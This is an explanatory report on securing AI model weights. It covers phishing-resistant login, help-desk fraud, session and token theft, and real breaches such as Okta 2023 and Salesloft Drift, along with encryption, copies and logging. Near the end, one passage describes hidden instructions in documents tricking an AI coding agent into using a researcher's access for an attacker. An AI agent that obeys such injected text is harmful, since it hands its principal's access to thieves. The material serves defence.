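Google began requiring hardware keys for its staff in early 2017. By July 2018, nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts, the company told Krebs on Security (*Google*, 2018). A 2019 case study from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, repeated the result. How often employees had to use the key depended on the sensitivity of the application, according to Engadget's *Mandatory keys cut successful phishing attacks on Google to zero* (2018). RAND's rule for the weights follows the same principle.

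The number of employees is impressive, but this was not an experiment, because Google kept no comparison group on codes. Google could also count only the takeovers it knew about, and it had introduced the keys well before making them compulsory. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, studied a two-year deployment that began inside Google and found that both security and user satisfaction rose. All of its authors worked for Google, which had helped develop the technology.

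In a year-long study of ordinary users' accounts, Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego examined 350,000 hijacking attempts, drawing on 1.2 million users and 14 kinds of login challenge (Thubron, *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*). *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) reports the share of attacks that each kind of challenge blocked.

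| Challenge | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Question, such as the place of the last login | Effective, no figure | As low as 10% | Weak, no figure |

No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. These users had chosen the keys themselves and were probably more careful than average, which may explain some of the difference. The percentages also come from extra checks Google made when a login looked suspicious, so a company that asks for a code at every login might get somewhat different results.

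Most of the targeted attackers were not elite. Some belonged to "hack for hire" groups that charged about $750 to break into an account and kept trying for more than a month if the first message failed. That price is within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur. If a text code blocks 76% of such attacks and ten employees can reach the weights, an attacker who tries all ten has about a 94% chance of getting into at least one account, assuming the attempts are independent. The chance may be higher today because relay kits have become easier to obtain since 2019.

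The clearest test of keys against a relay came in July 2022, when criminals attacked the internet company Cloudflare (Cloudflare, 2022). Within one minute, at least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's login page. The criminals had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to catch it. The page immediately forwarded each password to the attackers and then asked for a one-time code.

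Three employees, about 4% of those known to have received the message, entered their passwords. The attackers tried the passwords on the real site but could not log in, because every Cloudflare application required a hardware key. Cloudflare (2022) wrote in a separate post that it switched to phishing-resistant second factors in February 2021.

Cloudflare's security team blocked the fake address on company devices within three minutes of the first messages. The hosting company took the page down after 37 minutes, and the team reset the stolen passwords 11 minutes later. Even this quick response would have been too slow against a relayed code, which works within seconds. The software company Twilio suffered a very similar attack at around the same time, and the attackers got in. The two companies may have differed in other ways, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits, but it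 is hard to explain the failed logins at Cloudflare by anything other than the keys.

Most companies haven't adopted phishing-resistant login. Okta, which sells identity software, found that about 70% of its business customers' users logged in with MFA in January 2025, but only about 14% used a phishing-resistant method. Criminals can therefore still profit from stealing login codes, and a developer that uses security keys is a harder target than most. This helps against opportunists, who can go elsewhere, but a gang that wants one particular model will look for another way to get a login.

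### Weaker methods left in place

The easiest way around a key is often the "try another way" option on the real login page. If the account also accepts text codes, an attacker can use a fake page to tell the employee that the key isn't working and ask for a code instead. Adding a key to such an account makes login more convenient for the employee but not much safer.

NIST's middle grade, AAL2, requires a service to offer at least one phishing-resistant login method but doesn't require it to turn off the others. A developer could therefore meet AAL2 while every researcher still logged in with codes sent by text message. At this grade, only federal agencies have to make their own staff use phishing-resistant login. AAL3, the top grade, requires it for everyone.

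Companies keep weaker login methods as a fallback for people who can't use their usual one. In an experiment that Thomas and Moscicki describe, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it, and 34% couldn't remember their secondary email address. If a researcher loses their only key the night before a deadline, somebody will be under pressure to let them in another way. Employees can avoid this by registering a second key on their first day and keeping it somewhere safe. At $50 a key, two each for 1,000 employees would cost $100,000, a small sum for a company that spends many millions on training one model. The company can then remove codes as a login method from every account that can reach the weights.

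### Account recovery and new devices

An attacker can also register their own key to the employee's account. The company's system will then accept each login with that key as a valid, phishing-resistant login by the employee.

NIST requires a user who is adding a device to first log in at the highest grade that both the account and the new device can support. The company must also notify the user through a separate channel. If an account uses only codes, a criminal who relays one password and one code has logged in at AAL2 and can add their own device, and only the notification might reveal the attack. If the account accepts only hardware keys, the criminal can't log in this way to add a device.

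Users who have lost every device need account recovery. They may present a recovery code they printed in advance, receive one at an address on file, get help from a trusted contact, or prove their identity again. NIST wants printed codes to have at least 64 random bits, while a code sent by email or text can be six digits. The rules also depend on how thoroughly the company first checked the person's identity. If it checked in person and recorded a biometric such as a fingerprint, recovering an AAL3 account requires a match with that record. If the check was less thorough, an AAL3 account follows the same recovery rules as an AAL2 account, so a developer's strongest login could be no safer than a medium-strength recovery process.

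Developers have an advantage over online services in replacing lost keys, because they know their employees and can usually meet them. A researcher who has lost both keys can come to the office, show identification and collect a new one from someone who knows them by sight. This takes longer for remote staff, and the company has to accept that a researcher may lose a day's work.

### Fraud by telephone

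Criminals often phone someone who can operate the recovery system instead of attacking it directly. A help-desk worker's job is to get people back to work quickly, and the caller may know an employee's name, manager and staff number from social media or an earlier leak.

In July 2025 the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued its IT contractor Cognizant for $380 million over a 2023 break-in. According to the complaint, a criminal phoned the help desk, claimed to be an employee who couldn't log in, and got new passwords and MFA resets from agents who never checked the caller's identity. Cognizant denied blame and said Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services. If the complaint is accurate, the caller needed no technical skill at that stage.

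The British retailer Marks & Spencer suffered a cyberattack in April 2025 that it expected to cut its profit by about £300 million. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. Press reports linked the attack to Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young, English-speaking criminals known for impersonating people over the phone. A call takes so little effort that such a group can try many companies in a week.

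Other callers go to employees instead of the help desk. In a campaign that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in June 2025, criminals posed as IT support and talked staff at about 20 organisations through approving an app in Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. The app was an altered version of a real data-export tool, and it gave the criminals access to the records. Google disclosed in August that one of its own Salesforce systems had been breached in the campaign. Google had required its employees to use security keys for eight years, but the method works even if an employee logs in to the real site with a real key, because the employee then grants access to the criminals' app.

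In January 2026 Mandiant reported another wave of attacks, in which callers told employees that the company was updating its MFA settings. The callers sent them to fake login pages with the company's branding, collected their passwords and codes, and registered new devices in their names. FIDO2 would have stopped the login at the fake page, so Mandiant recommended security keys or passkeys. The same kind of criminals can use a stolen code at one company and an approval screen at another, so a developer has to defend against both.

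### Defences against telephone fraud

The most reliable defence is to make it technically impossible for help desk staff to reset accounts with access to the weights, so that a caller can't persuade them to do it. A few members of the security team can handle those resets instead, with a second person's approval.

For other accounts, the help desk can hang up and call back on the number in the staff records, provided that nobody has changed it recently. A SIM swap defeats this check, so for more sensitive accounts the employee's manager should also confirm the request by video or in person. Questions about birth dates or staff numbers are a poor test because criminals collect these facts. Recognising the caller's voice is no better, since software can now copy a voice from a short recording. NIST bans voice comparison as a login factor.

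The company can also alert the employee at every address it has for them and wait some hours before a newly registered device can access anything sensitive. This gives an employee who didn't request the change time to report it. NIST requires these alerts to include clear instructions and a contact for reporting. The delay would be too disruptive if it applied to every forgotten password, but researchers with two keys should rarely need a full recovery.

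Administrators can counter calls like those in the Salesforce campaign by blocking employees from connecting new apps without approval. They can also prevent staff from installing remote-control programs, which callers often ask for as "support tools". The attackers who targeted Cloudflare would have sent a download of one such program, AnyDesk, to anyone who got past the code page. Once the program is running, a criminal can wait for the employee to log in properly and then use the open session or copy its token, however strong the login is.

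## How does a company's identity system decide who may reach the weights?

A company's identity system uses a login to establish who is asking, then runs further checks to decide whether that person may open the weights. These checks usually take less than a second, and the employee rarely notices them. After a successful login, the system issues a session token, and a criminal who copies the token can use it without logging in. Programs also have credentials, but no person is present to touch a security key when a program logs in.

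### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher at lab.example wants to fine-tune a model and asks to read a checkpoint in the company's weight store. The store leaves the login to the company's identity provider, the central service that checks users and tells other systems who they are. A typical request goes as follows:

1. The researcher opens the store's page. The store finds no session token in the request and sends the browser to the identity provider.
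2. The identity provider checks the user, who signs in with a FIDO2 key.
3. It checks the device. Management software on the laptop reports whether the company owns it, whether the disk is encrypted and whether any updates are missing.
4. It sends the browser back to the store with a signed statement, which contains the researcher's identity, the system the statement is for and the time it expires.
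5. The store checks the signature and issues a session token, which the browser attaches to every later request.
6. The store looks up the researcher's role and compares it with the permissions on the checkpoint.
7. The store grants or refuses access and records the decision.

A researcher who has the right key but an unpatched laptop fails at step 3. A salesperson with a well-maintained laptop can get as far as step 6, but fails there because their role doesn't match.

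The role lookup can give people access they don't need if the roles are too broad. At SL1, RAND expects a small number of roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. If everyone in "engineering" can read the weights, so can the engineer who maintains the billing system, and so can a criminal who takes over that engineer's session. SL2 reduces this risk because the security team tracks access rights and removes unnecessary ones. SL2 also requires requests for the weights to come from the company's internal network or through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel into that network.

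### Single sign-on

With single sign-on, which RAND includes in SL1, employees log in at the identity provider, and other systems rely on its signed statements. Without single sign-on, a company with 50 applications would have 50 login pages to protect, and its employees would have 50 passwords, some probably identical. Single sign-on lets the company require security keys for all 50 applications in one place. When someone leaves, the company closes one account, though it must also end any sessions still open in the applications.

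An administrator's login to the identity provider then becomes the most valuable login in the company. A criminal who had it could register a new key for a researcher, or add an account to the fine-tuning team, and all 50 applications would accept the change. The company therefore needs to keep the number of administrators small, give them hardware keys, and have them use separate accounts for everyday work. Most companies are still better off with this arrangement, because they can guard one login system much better than 50.

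The benefit of single sign-on depends on disabling other ways to log in, because many applications keep their own password page after a company connects them. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that many of the Snowflake accounts that criminals entered in 2024 either had no connection to an identity provider or let users bypass it. Such accounts often belong to former employees whose access the company only partly removed, or to programs it no longer uses. Okta sells single sign-on, but its explanation fits what Mandiant found.

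### Zero trust at each security level

On a traditional office network, a computer inside the outer firewall can reach many systems without further checks. Under zero trust, the company assumes that an intruder may already be on the network, so it checks each request and grants only the access needed. The *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides the move to zero trust into four stages: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. RAND uses these stages as minimum requirements for SL1 to SL4. The first three stages differ as follows.

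| | Traditional (SL1) | Initial (SL2) | Advanced (SL3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Password or MFA | MFA, plus checks such as location or activity | Phishing-resistant MFA, starting to cover everyone |
| Device | No check required | Some devices report their condition before they get access | The company verifies the device's condition |
| Access rights | Permanent, with periodic review | They expire, with automated review | For one session, limited to the task |
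| Network | Few restrictions inside the outer wall | The most important systems start to be separate | Many applications have their own boundary |
| Encryption keys | Managed by hand or case by case | The company starts to write formal rules | No keys written into code; regular replacement |

Most organisations start at Traditional, so this requirement adds almost nothing to SL1. A password alone would satisfy it, so RAND has to require MFA separately.

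The most useful change at SL2 is that access expires. Suppose a researcher leaves the fine-tuning team in March. Under Traditional, the researcher can still read the weights until somebody reviews the access list, perhaps the following winter. Under Initial, the access expires unless someone renews it. Under Advanced, the researcher only ever had access for particular sessions, so there is little to revoke. RAND's SL3 list similarly includes a rule that nobody has persistent access to the weights.

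CISA's stages don't match the RAND levels exactly. The Initial stage allows codes sent by text message, but RAND's separate FIDO rule makes SL2 stricter for anything that touches the weights. RAND has no similar rule for many machine credentials. SL2 requires a key management system for the keys that decrypt the weights, but CISA doesn't rule out secrets in code until the Advanced stage. A developer could arguably meet SL2 while a script in its code still contained a key to its cloud account.

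CISA wrote the Zero Trust Maturity Model for federal agencies and calls it a general guide, not a strict set of requirements. In many entries, CISA writes only that an agency "begins to" do something, so two developers could both claim the Initial stage even if one runs device checks on every laptop and the other on only a few.

### How infostealers take a session

Websites usually keep the session token in a cookie, a small file in the browser, and treat whoever presents the cookie as the logged-in user. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) describes how infostealers exploit this. Once on a computer, the malware reads cookies from the browser's files and memory and sends them to a server the criminal controls. The criminal can then load them into another browser and continue the session. Many cookies stay valid for a long time,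 so criminals also bundle and sell them.

A security key doesn't help at this point, because the real employee has already used it. If an infostealer finds no open session when it arrives, it can wait until the user logs in to a new account and take that token (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*).

The damage depends on which token the criminal gets. A session cookie for the weight store gives access to that store, but one for the identity provider may give access to every application the employee can use. Criminals also sell stolen sessions in bundles, so an opportunist with no particular interest in AI could buy a thousand and find that one belongs to a researcher.

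### The Okta breach of 2023

Criminals can also steal session tokens without infecting anyone's laptop. In autumn 2023 an intruder took them from the customer support system of Okta, an identity provider. Customers with a technical problem may send support staff a HAR file, which is a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. Some of these recordings contained session tokens that still worked.

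The intruder had access from September 28 to October 17 and reached files belonging to 134 of Okta's customers, out of 18,400 according to The Hacker News' *Okta Data Breach* (2023). Bradbury's *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023) reported that the intruder used the tokens to hijack sessions at five of those customers. Three have identified themselves: the password manager company 1Password, the security company BeyondTrust, and Cloudflare. All three sell security products, so they were unlikely to have been careless about security.

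The attacker got in through a service account, an account meant for a program, with permission to view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had been saved in that profile. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, thought the most likely explanation was that someone had then broken into the employee's Google account or a personal device.

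1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on September 29, one day after the access began. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. For 14 days, Okta's investigators missed the downloads in their own logs because they searched for the event logged when a user opens a file through a support case. The intruder had gone straight to a page listing all files, which produces a different event. On October 13, BeyondTrust supplied a network address that the intruder had used, which led Okta to the service account. Okta disabled the account on October 17, 18 days after the first report.

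The count of 134 also understated the theft. Bradbury later disclosed in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the intruder had downloaded a report containing users' names and email addresses, which are useful for phishing and for calls to help desks.

Okta stopped staff from using personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops, and made its customers' administrators log in again whenever their network changed. For an AI developer, blocking personal profiles is a cheap way to close a route of attack that no login rule covers.

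### Protecting a session after login

The simplest defence is to make sessions short. A token stolen at a random moment in a 12-hour session has six hours left on average, enough to copy a 500 GB model five times at one gigabit per second. With a one-hour session, the average falls to 30 minutes, less than half the time one copy takes. As with the 60-second rule, the store also has to check the token again during a long transfer. If the malware is still on the laptop, it can steal the next token too.

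A company can also tie the token to a network, as Okta did for administrators. A criminal who presents the token from another network then has to log in. This works better for people who work from an office or through a VPN than for people who change networks all day.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google developed for its Chrome browser, tie the session to the computer. At login, the browser creates a key pair and keeps the private key in a security chip. The website issues a short-lived cookie and renews it only if the browser proves that it still has the private key. A criminal can copy the cookie but not the key, so the stolen session soon ends.

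Chrome 146 brought DBSC to Windows users in April 2026, with macOS to follow. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), it has been on by default since May 28 for users of Google Workspace, the company's office software, in Chrome on Windows. In a notice titled *Intent to Ship*, Chrome's developers promise to support all platforms eventually. But each website has to add DBSC for its own sessions, so an up-to-date browser doesn't protect a weight store that still issues ordinary cookies.

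Even a device-bound session is vulnerable to malware that stays on the laptop and sends its requests from there. For the weights, the best defense is to require a fresh login for each sensitive action. Under RAND's 60-second rule, someone with only a stolen token can't open the weights, because the store requires a touch of the researcher's key. Few companies are ready to do this everywhere, since most still don't use phishing-resistant login, but a developer needs it only for the systems that lead to the weights, which are a small part of its network.

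### Credentials for programs

A service that loads a model with no person present still has to identify itself, usually with a machine credential. A company can easily have more machine credentials than employees.

| Credential | What it does | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | Gives a program its own login | It has no clear owner, so nobody closes it |
| Key in code | Lets a script open cloud storage | Everyone who can read the code can use the key |
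| Build-system token | Lets the system that assembles software fetch code and install new versions | Anyone who can change the build steps may be able to use or copy it |
| Permission for an outside application | Lets another company's product read data | The other company stores the token |
| AI agent's credential | Lets the agent act for an employee | The agent may have all of the employee's rights |

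Criminals have stolen keys from the code of AI companies and other companies. When a key has been left in code, the company has to cancel it and issue another, because deleting it from the current version of the program still leaves it in the code's history.

Outside applications usually connect through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access without sharing a password. The user approves the connection once, and the service issues the application an access token, often with a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens. The connection may then work for months without another login. In 2025, criminals phoned employees at companies that use Salesforce and tricked them into approving a malicious application. Criminals can also steal a genuine application's tokens from the company that makes it.

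### The Salesloft Drift thefts

This happened on a large scale in August 2025. Drift was an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected the chatbot to those companies' Salesforce records.

The Record reports that the intruders had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub from March to June, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automatic sequences of build steps. They later got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft did not explain how they got into either the GitHub account or the Amazon environment. A key in the code or a build-system token could have let them move from GitHub to Amazon, but this is a guess.

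From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruders used the tokens to export Salesforce data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the intruders mainly wanted to collect more credentials. They searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and Snowflake tokens. They had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

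Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on August 20. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the application but, as Krebs on Security (2025) observed, didn't mention that attackers had already stolen tokens.

Cloudflare, whose security keys had stopped the 2022 phishing attack, was one of the victims. According to Cloudflare (2025), an intruder entered its Salesforce system on August 12 with Drift's credential and spent several days studying how the system was organised. On August 17 the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on August 23, six days after the export. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, though it saw no sign of misuse. The security keys offered no protection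 because the intruder did not log in as an employee.

Okta used Drift too, and the intruders tried a stolen token there. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* attributes their failure mainly to a setting that made Okta's Salesforce system accept connections only from approved network addresses. The intruders connected from somewhere else. Okta has an interest in promoting such controls, but the failed attempts in its logs are good evidence. Drift had published the addresses it would connect from, so other customers could have set the same limit. When criminals stole tokens from another software supplier, Gainsight, in October 2025, Okta again avoided a breach.

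The intruders stole customer records, not model weights, but an Amazon key pasted into a support case could open a weight store if its permissions were broad enough. The case is also hard to place in RAND's attacker classes. Analysts called the campaign opportunistic because the intruders took whatever the tokens opened, yet the intruders had spent months on the supplier. A developer can therefore be affected by a long operation even if nobody targeted it specifically.

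### Making stolen machine credentials useless

Okta recommends that companies assume criminals will find their keys and tokens, and make each one usable only in a known setting. The easiest way is to limit the network addresses it can be used from, because programs, unlike people, tend to connect from the same places. A stronger method is to tie the token to the program that received it. The program must prove that it holds a private key when it presents the token, much as a browser does with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), so someone who copies only the token can't use it.

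Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for services connected to its Salesforce system every week, so old copies stop working. But a thief who is still inside the supplier's systems can take the new secrets, and a theft that takes three minutes can finish well before the next replacement.

For a developer's own programs, a better approach is to stop storing long-lived keys. This is the purpose of short-lived workload identity:

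1. A program starts on a cloud machine or in the build system.
2. The platform running it provides a signed statement of which program or job it is.
3. The program sends the statement to the cloud provider's token service.
4. The service checks the signature and the company's rule, for instance that only the public service's model loader may read the finished weights.
5. It issues a token for that role alone, valid for perhaps an hour.

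With workload identity, the code contains no permanent key for a criminal to find, and a copied token soon expires. The access rule has to be narrow, because if it admits any job in the company's build system, anyone who can add a job can request the weights. An intruder who controls the approved program can also keep requesting new tokens until somebody notices. Neither baseline level requires workload identity by name, but a developer can usually set it up with its cloud provider's tools, and it removes a weakness that SL2 otherwise allows.

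AI agents pose the access problems of both people and programs. An agent that fixes code for a researcher may run for hours, and the easiest way to set it up is to let it use the researcher's session or a long-lived key. It then has all the researcher's access rights, including any right to read weights. Instructions hidden in a web page or document could trick it into using those rights for an attacker.

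A safer arrangement gives the agent its own identity, a role limited to the task and tokens that expire when the task ends. The logs then show whether the researcher or the agent opened a file. If the task requires the weights, the agent can request access, and the researcher can approve that one action with a security key.

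## How should weights be stored, copied and logged?

Criminals can steal the weights through the account of any person or program that can read them, so a company that follows least privilege grants read access only where a task requires it. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't need flexible access to the full weights, so a developer can deny it to most staff without disrupting their work.

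### Reading the files and running the model

Users send a model text and receive an answer without accessing the weights, which a program on the server has already loaded. Anyone who can read the weight files can also copy them.

| Who or what | What the task requires | Access to the weight files |
|---|---|---|
| Most employees | Send text and get answers | None |
| Researcher who tests the model's behaviour | Run thousands of prompts | None |
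| Researcher who fine-tunes the model | Start a training job on a chosen checkpoint | The job reads the checkpoint, but the researcher needn't |
| Researcher who studies the model's inner workings | Examine the weights themselves | Often full read access, because common tools require it |
| Program that loads the public service | Load the finished model | Read the finished weights only |
| Training system | Save checkpoints and resume from the latest | Write new files and read recent ones, but not delete |
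| Backup program | Copy encrypted files | Read the encrypted files, without the key |

Some people can reach the weights without being on the list of permitted readers. An engineer who can edit the loading program could make it send the weights somewhere else, and an administrator who controls permissions could add a new reader. RAND's rules for sensitive interactions therefore also cover such code and settings. A developer that counts only the permitted readers will underestimate how many accounts a criminal could use to reach the weights.

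SL2 narrows SL1's broad roles by having the security team regularly remove unnecessary access rights from people, devices, services and automated processes. The team can find these rights by comparing permissions with access logs. If a researcher hasn't opened a checkpoint for 60 days, the system can withdraw access and send instructions for requesting it again. Emergency accounts need an exception because they may go unused for years. The company can keep them disabled and set off an alarm whenever someone enables one.

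Few companies keep their permissions this tidy. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that 99% of the more than 680,000 cloud users, roles and services it analysed had excessive permissions, some of them unused for 60 days or more. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, and its figure doesn't show how many of the excess permissions gave access to anything valuable. But it suggests that excess permissions build up almost everywhere unless someone keeps removing them.

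The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. SL2 doesn't specify a number. The number matters less if a developer gives researchers more ways to work on the model without opening the weight files.

### How encryption protects stored weights

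Encryption scrambles a file so nobody can read it without the key. SL1 requires at least 128-bit encryption in storage and whenever the weights cross an untrusted network such as the internet. SL2 requires at least 256-bit encryption in storage and bans sending unencrypted weights over public channels.

The longer key makes little difference against criminals. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a computer testing a trillion per second would need about 10 billion billion years to try them all. A 256-bit key adds a margin of safety, for instance against future quantum computers, but a thief today would try to steal either key rather than guess it.

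SL2 helps more by requiring a key management system, a separate service that guards keys and decides who may use them. Under the usual arrangement, a program stores the weights as follows:

1. The program asks the key management system for a data key, a random 256-bit number.
2. The system returns the data key in two forms. One is ready to use, and the other is encrypted with a master key that never leaves the system.
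3. The program encrypts the weights with the usable data key and then erases that key from its memory.
4. It saves the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights.

To open the weights again:

1. A program fetches the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
2. It sends the encrypted data key to the key management system, together with its own credential.
3. The system checks the credential, checks whether this program may use the master key, and records the request.
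4. If the answer is yes, the system decrypts the data key and returns it.
5. The program decrypts the weights in memory.

The key management system handles only the 32-byte data key, so the 500 GB of weights never passes through it. A thief who takes a disk or a backup tape gets encrypted files and an encrypted key. If the company suspects a theft, it can disable the master key so that nobody can decrypt any copy that depends on it. Disabling the master key doesn't help if the thief has already obtained the data key or a decrypted copy.

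The arrangement also allows separate permissions for fetching the files and using the key. If an employee accidentally makes the storage folder public, outsiders still can't read the weights. But many cloud services automatically decrypt files for anyone with permission to read them, which removes the second check. For SL2, RAND requires authentication for the decryption keys themselves, so that a permission setting alone is not enough to read the weights.

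### What encryption cannot stop

A criminal who takes over an account with both permissions still gets the decrypted weights, because the credential is genuine. Encryption therefore offers little protection against stolen sessions and machine credentials.

It also does not protect the decrypted weights in the memory of a running server. An intruder with full control of the server can copy them, and a flaw in the chips' software can also expose them. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program on a machine read data, which could include weights, that another program had left in the memory of the graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. RAND does not include the main defence, confidential computing, until SL4.

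Emergency access is another way around encryption. Several experts told RAND that even companies with many layers of defence may have a few people with "break glass" access, which can include every encryption key. These people may work in operations or the legal department, and some know little about security. A criminal who deceives one of them over the phone could gain more access than by deceiving a researcher, so they need hardware security keys at least as much as researchers do.

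### The link that exposed 38 terabytes

In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz discovered that a link on a public web page gave access to 38 terabytes of Microsoft's private files. Its report, *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, traces the leak to a single access token.

To share image recognition models on GitHub, Microsoft researchers used a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed web address that opens files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for anyone who has it. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them, and when it expires. Outside users only needed to read the models, but the researchers' token covered the entire storage account, allowed the holder to overwrite and delete files, and was valid until October 2051.

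The private files included backups of two former employees' computers, in which Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company reported finding unreleased weights, but 38 TB is equivalent to 76 copies of a 500 GB model.

Permission to overwrite files created a second danger. The models were in a format that can contain program code, so an attacker could have replaced one with a version that ran malware on the computer of anyone who downloaded and opened it.

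The link first appeared on GitHub in July 2020. Its token was due to expire in October 2021, but a day after the expiry date somebody extended it by 30 years. Microsoft cancelled the token on June 24, 2023, two days after Wiz reported the link.

Administrators had little chance of noticing the token in Azure. The storage account still looked private, and Azure kept no record of the token because the user's browser creates this kind of token with the account's key. To cancel one such token, an administrator has to replace the account key, which also breaks every other token signed with that key.

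Microsoft found no flaw in Azure and attributed the leak to how its researcher had created and shared the token. It advises users to limit each token to as few files as possible, grant only the rights needed, and set it to expire within an hour. The one-hour limit suits a program that can request a new token, but a link on a public page would stop working before most readers found it. Wiz's suggestion of a separate storage account for public files suits such links better, because a badly configured token could then expose only files already meant for the public.

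Encryption made no difference, because Azure encrypts stored files automatically and decrypts them for anyone with a valid token. A developer can disable this kind of link for the accounts that hold weights.

### Keeping weights off laptops

SL1 lets employees keep some copies of the weights outside the cloud. SL2 requires all copies to stay on servers with built-in access control and encryption, rather than being stored as what RAND calls "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system".

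Weights stored on a laptop are exposed if it is lost or stolen. RAND cites an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs whose stolen laptop held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. An infostealer on a laptop can also take files from the disk as well as session tokens. A 500 GB model fits on an ordinary laptop but is far too large to run well on one, so researchers lose little if they have to leave it on the server.

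In the 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on SL5, said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become less common. She also estimated, from informal contact with the companies, that most leading developers were just finishing SL2. A developer that still had weights on laptops had not finished SL2.

### Forgotten copies

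Training produces copies of the weights faster than anyone can track by hand. Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion weights for 90 days and saves a 2 TB checkpoint each day. By the end, the developer has 90 checkpoints, or 180 TB, and the last few are almost as good as the finished model. Researchers make more copies to test ideas or move jobs to another group of servers. They may intend to delete these within a week, but the copies can remain if the project changes or the researcher leaves.

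Attackers look for leftover copies because companies guard them less carefully. According to RAND, Uber kept backups of its user data in a software testing environment, and intruders took the data from there.

Although RAND stresses keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, its detailed rules for SL2 allow untracked copies on the internal network. The company must either prevent people from making copies that break the storage rules or search for such copies regularly.

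A search can use three methods, and each misses something:

- **File size.** The program lists unusually large files. An AI developer also has enormous files of training data, and software often splits a model into pieces of a few gigabytes.
- **Fingerprints.** The program computes a short digest of each file and compares it with the digests of known weights. This finds exact copies, but changing a single number changes the digest, so it misses fine-tuned or compressed versions.
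- **Access logs.** The team lists everyone who read a whole model and asks where the data went. This catches altered copies too, but only those made from a source that kept logs.

No search method finds a copy on a server that is missing from the company's records, or on a drive in somebody's desk. With weekly searches, a forbidden copy would also exist for three and a half days on average before anyone found it, and a thief can make a copy, send it out and delete it between searches.

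The search rule is therefore a workable and useful way to clean up after careless colleagues, but a poor way to catch a thief. A developer that relies on it alone would always have some weakly guarded copies. Preventing these copies is easier to keep up than searching for them. Jobs can read a model directly from the central store so that researchers don't need their own copies, and temporary storage can delete files after 30 days unless the owner renews them. Searches can then look for any copies these measures miss.

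RAND's 2026 guide recommends keeping a central inventory of models in production and backing up the weights regularly. Both are sensible, but each backup is another copy to guard, and the inventory would miss most leftover copies, which come from training and research. The company can extend the inventory to every checkpoint and record an owner and a deletion date for each.

### What the logs should contain

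SL2's log covers every sensitive action, not just opening the weights. RAND doesn't list the details to record, but an investigator would want at least the following.

| Detail | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Account, device and network address | A familiar program connecting from an unfamiliar place |
| File opened and amount of data read | Whether someone checked a file or copied all of it |
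| Requests to the key management system | Decryption of a copy that has no log of its own |
| Refused requests | Someone testing what a stolen account can open |
| Changes to permissions or logging | Preparations for a theft |

The log must cover every way of opening the weights. Okta missed downloads in 2023 because its investigators searched for only one type of record.

Intruders also try to remove their traces. The one in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, for example, deleted the export job. SL2 therefore requires an append-only log, where systems can add entries but nobody can edit them. The weight store immediately sends each entry to a separate system that has its own administrators and blocks changes and deletions for a fixed period. That system can also include in each entry a digest of the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, its digest no longer matches the one stored in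 the next entry, which makes the change easy to detect.

An intruder who controls the weight store can still stop it from sending new log entries. The security team therefore needs an alert for when entries stop arriving, as well as alerts for suspicious events. A busy store that has logged nothing for ten minutes has probably broken down or been compromised.

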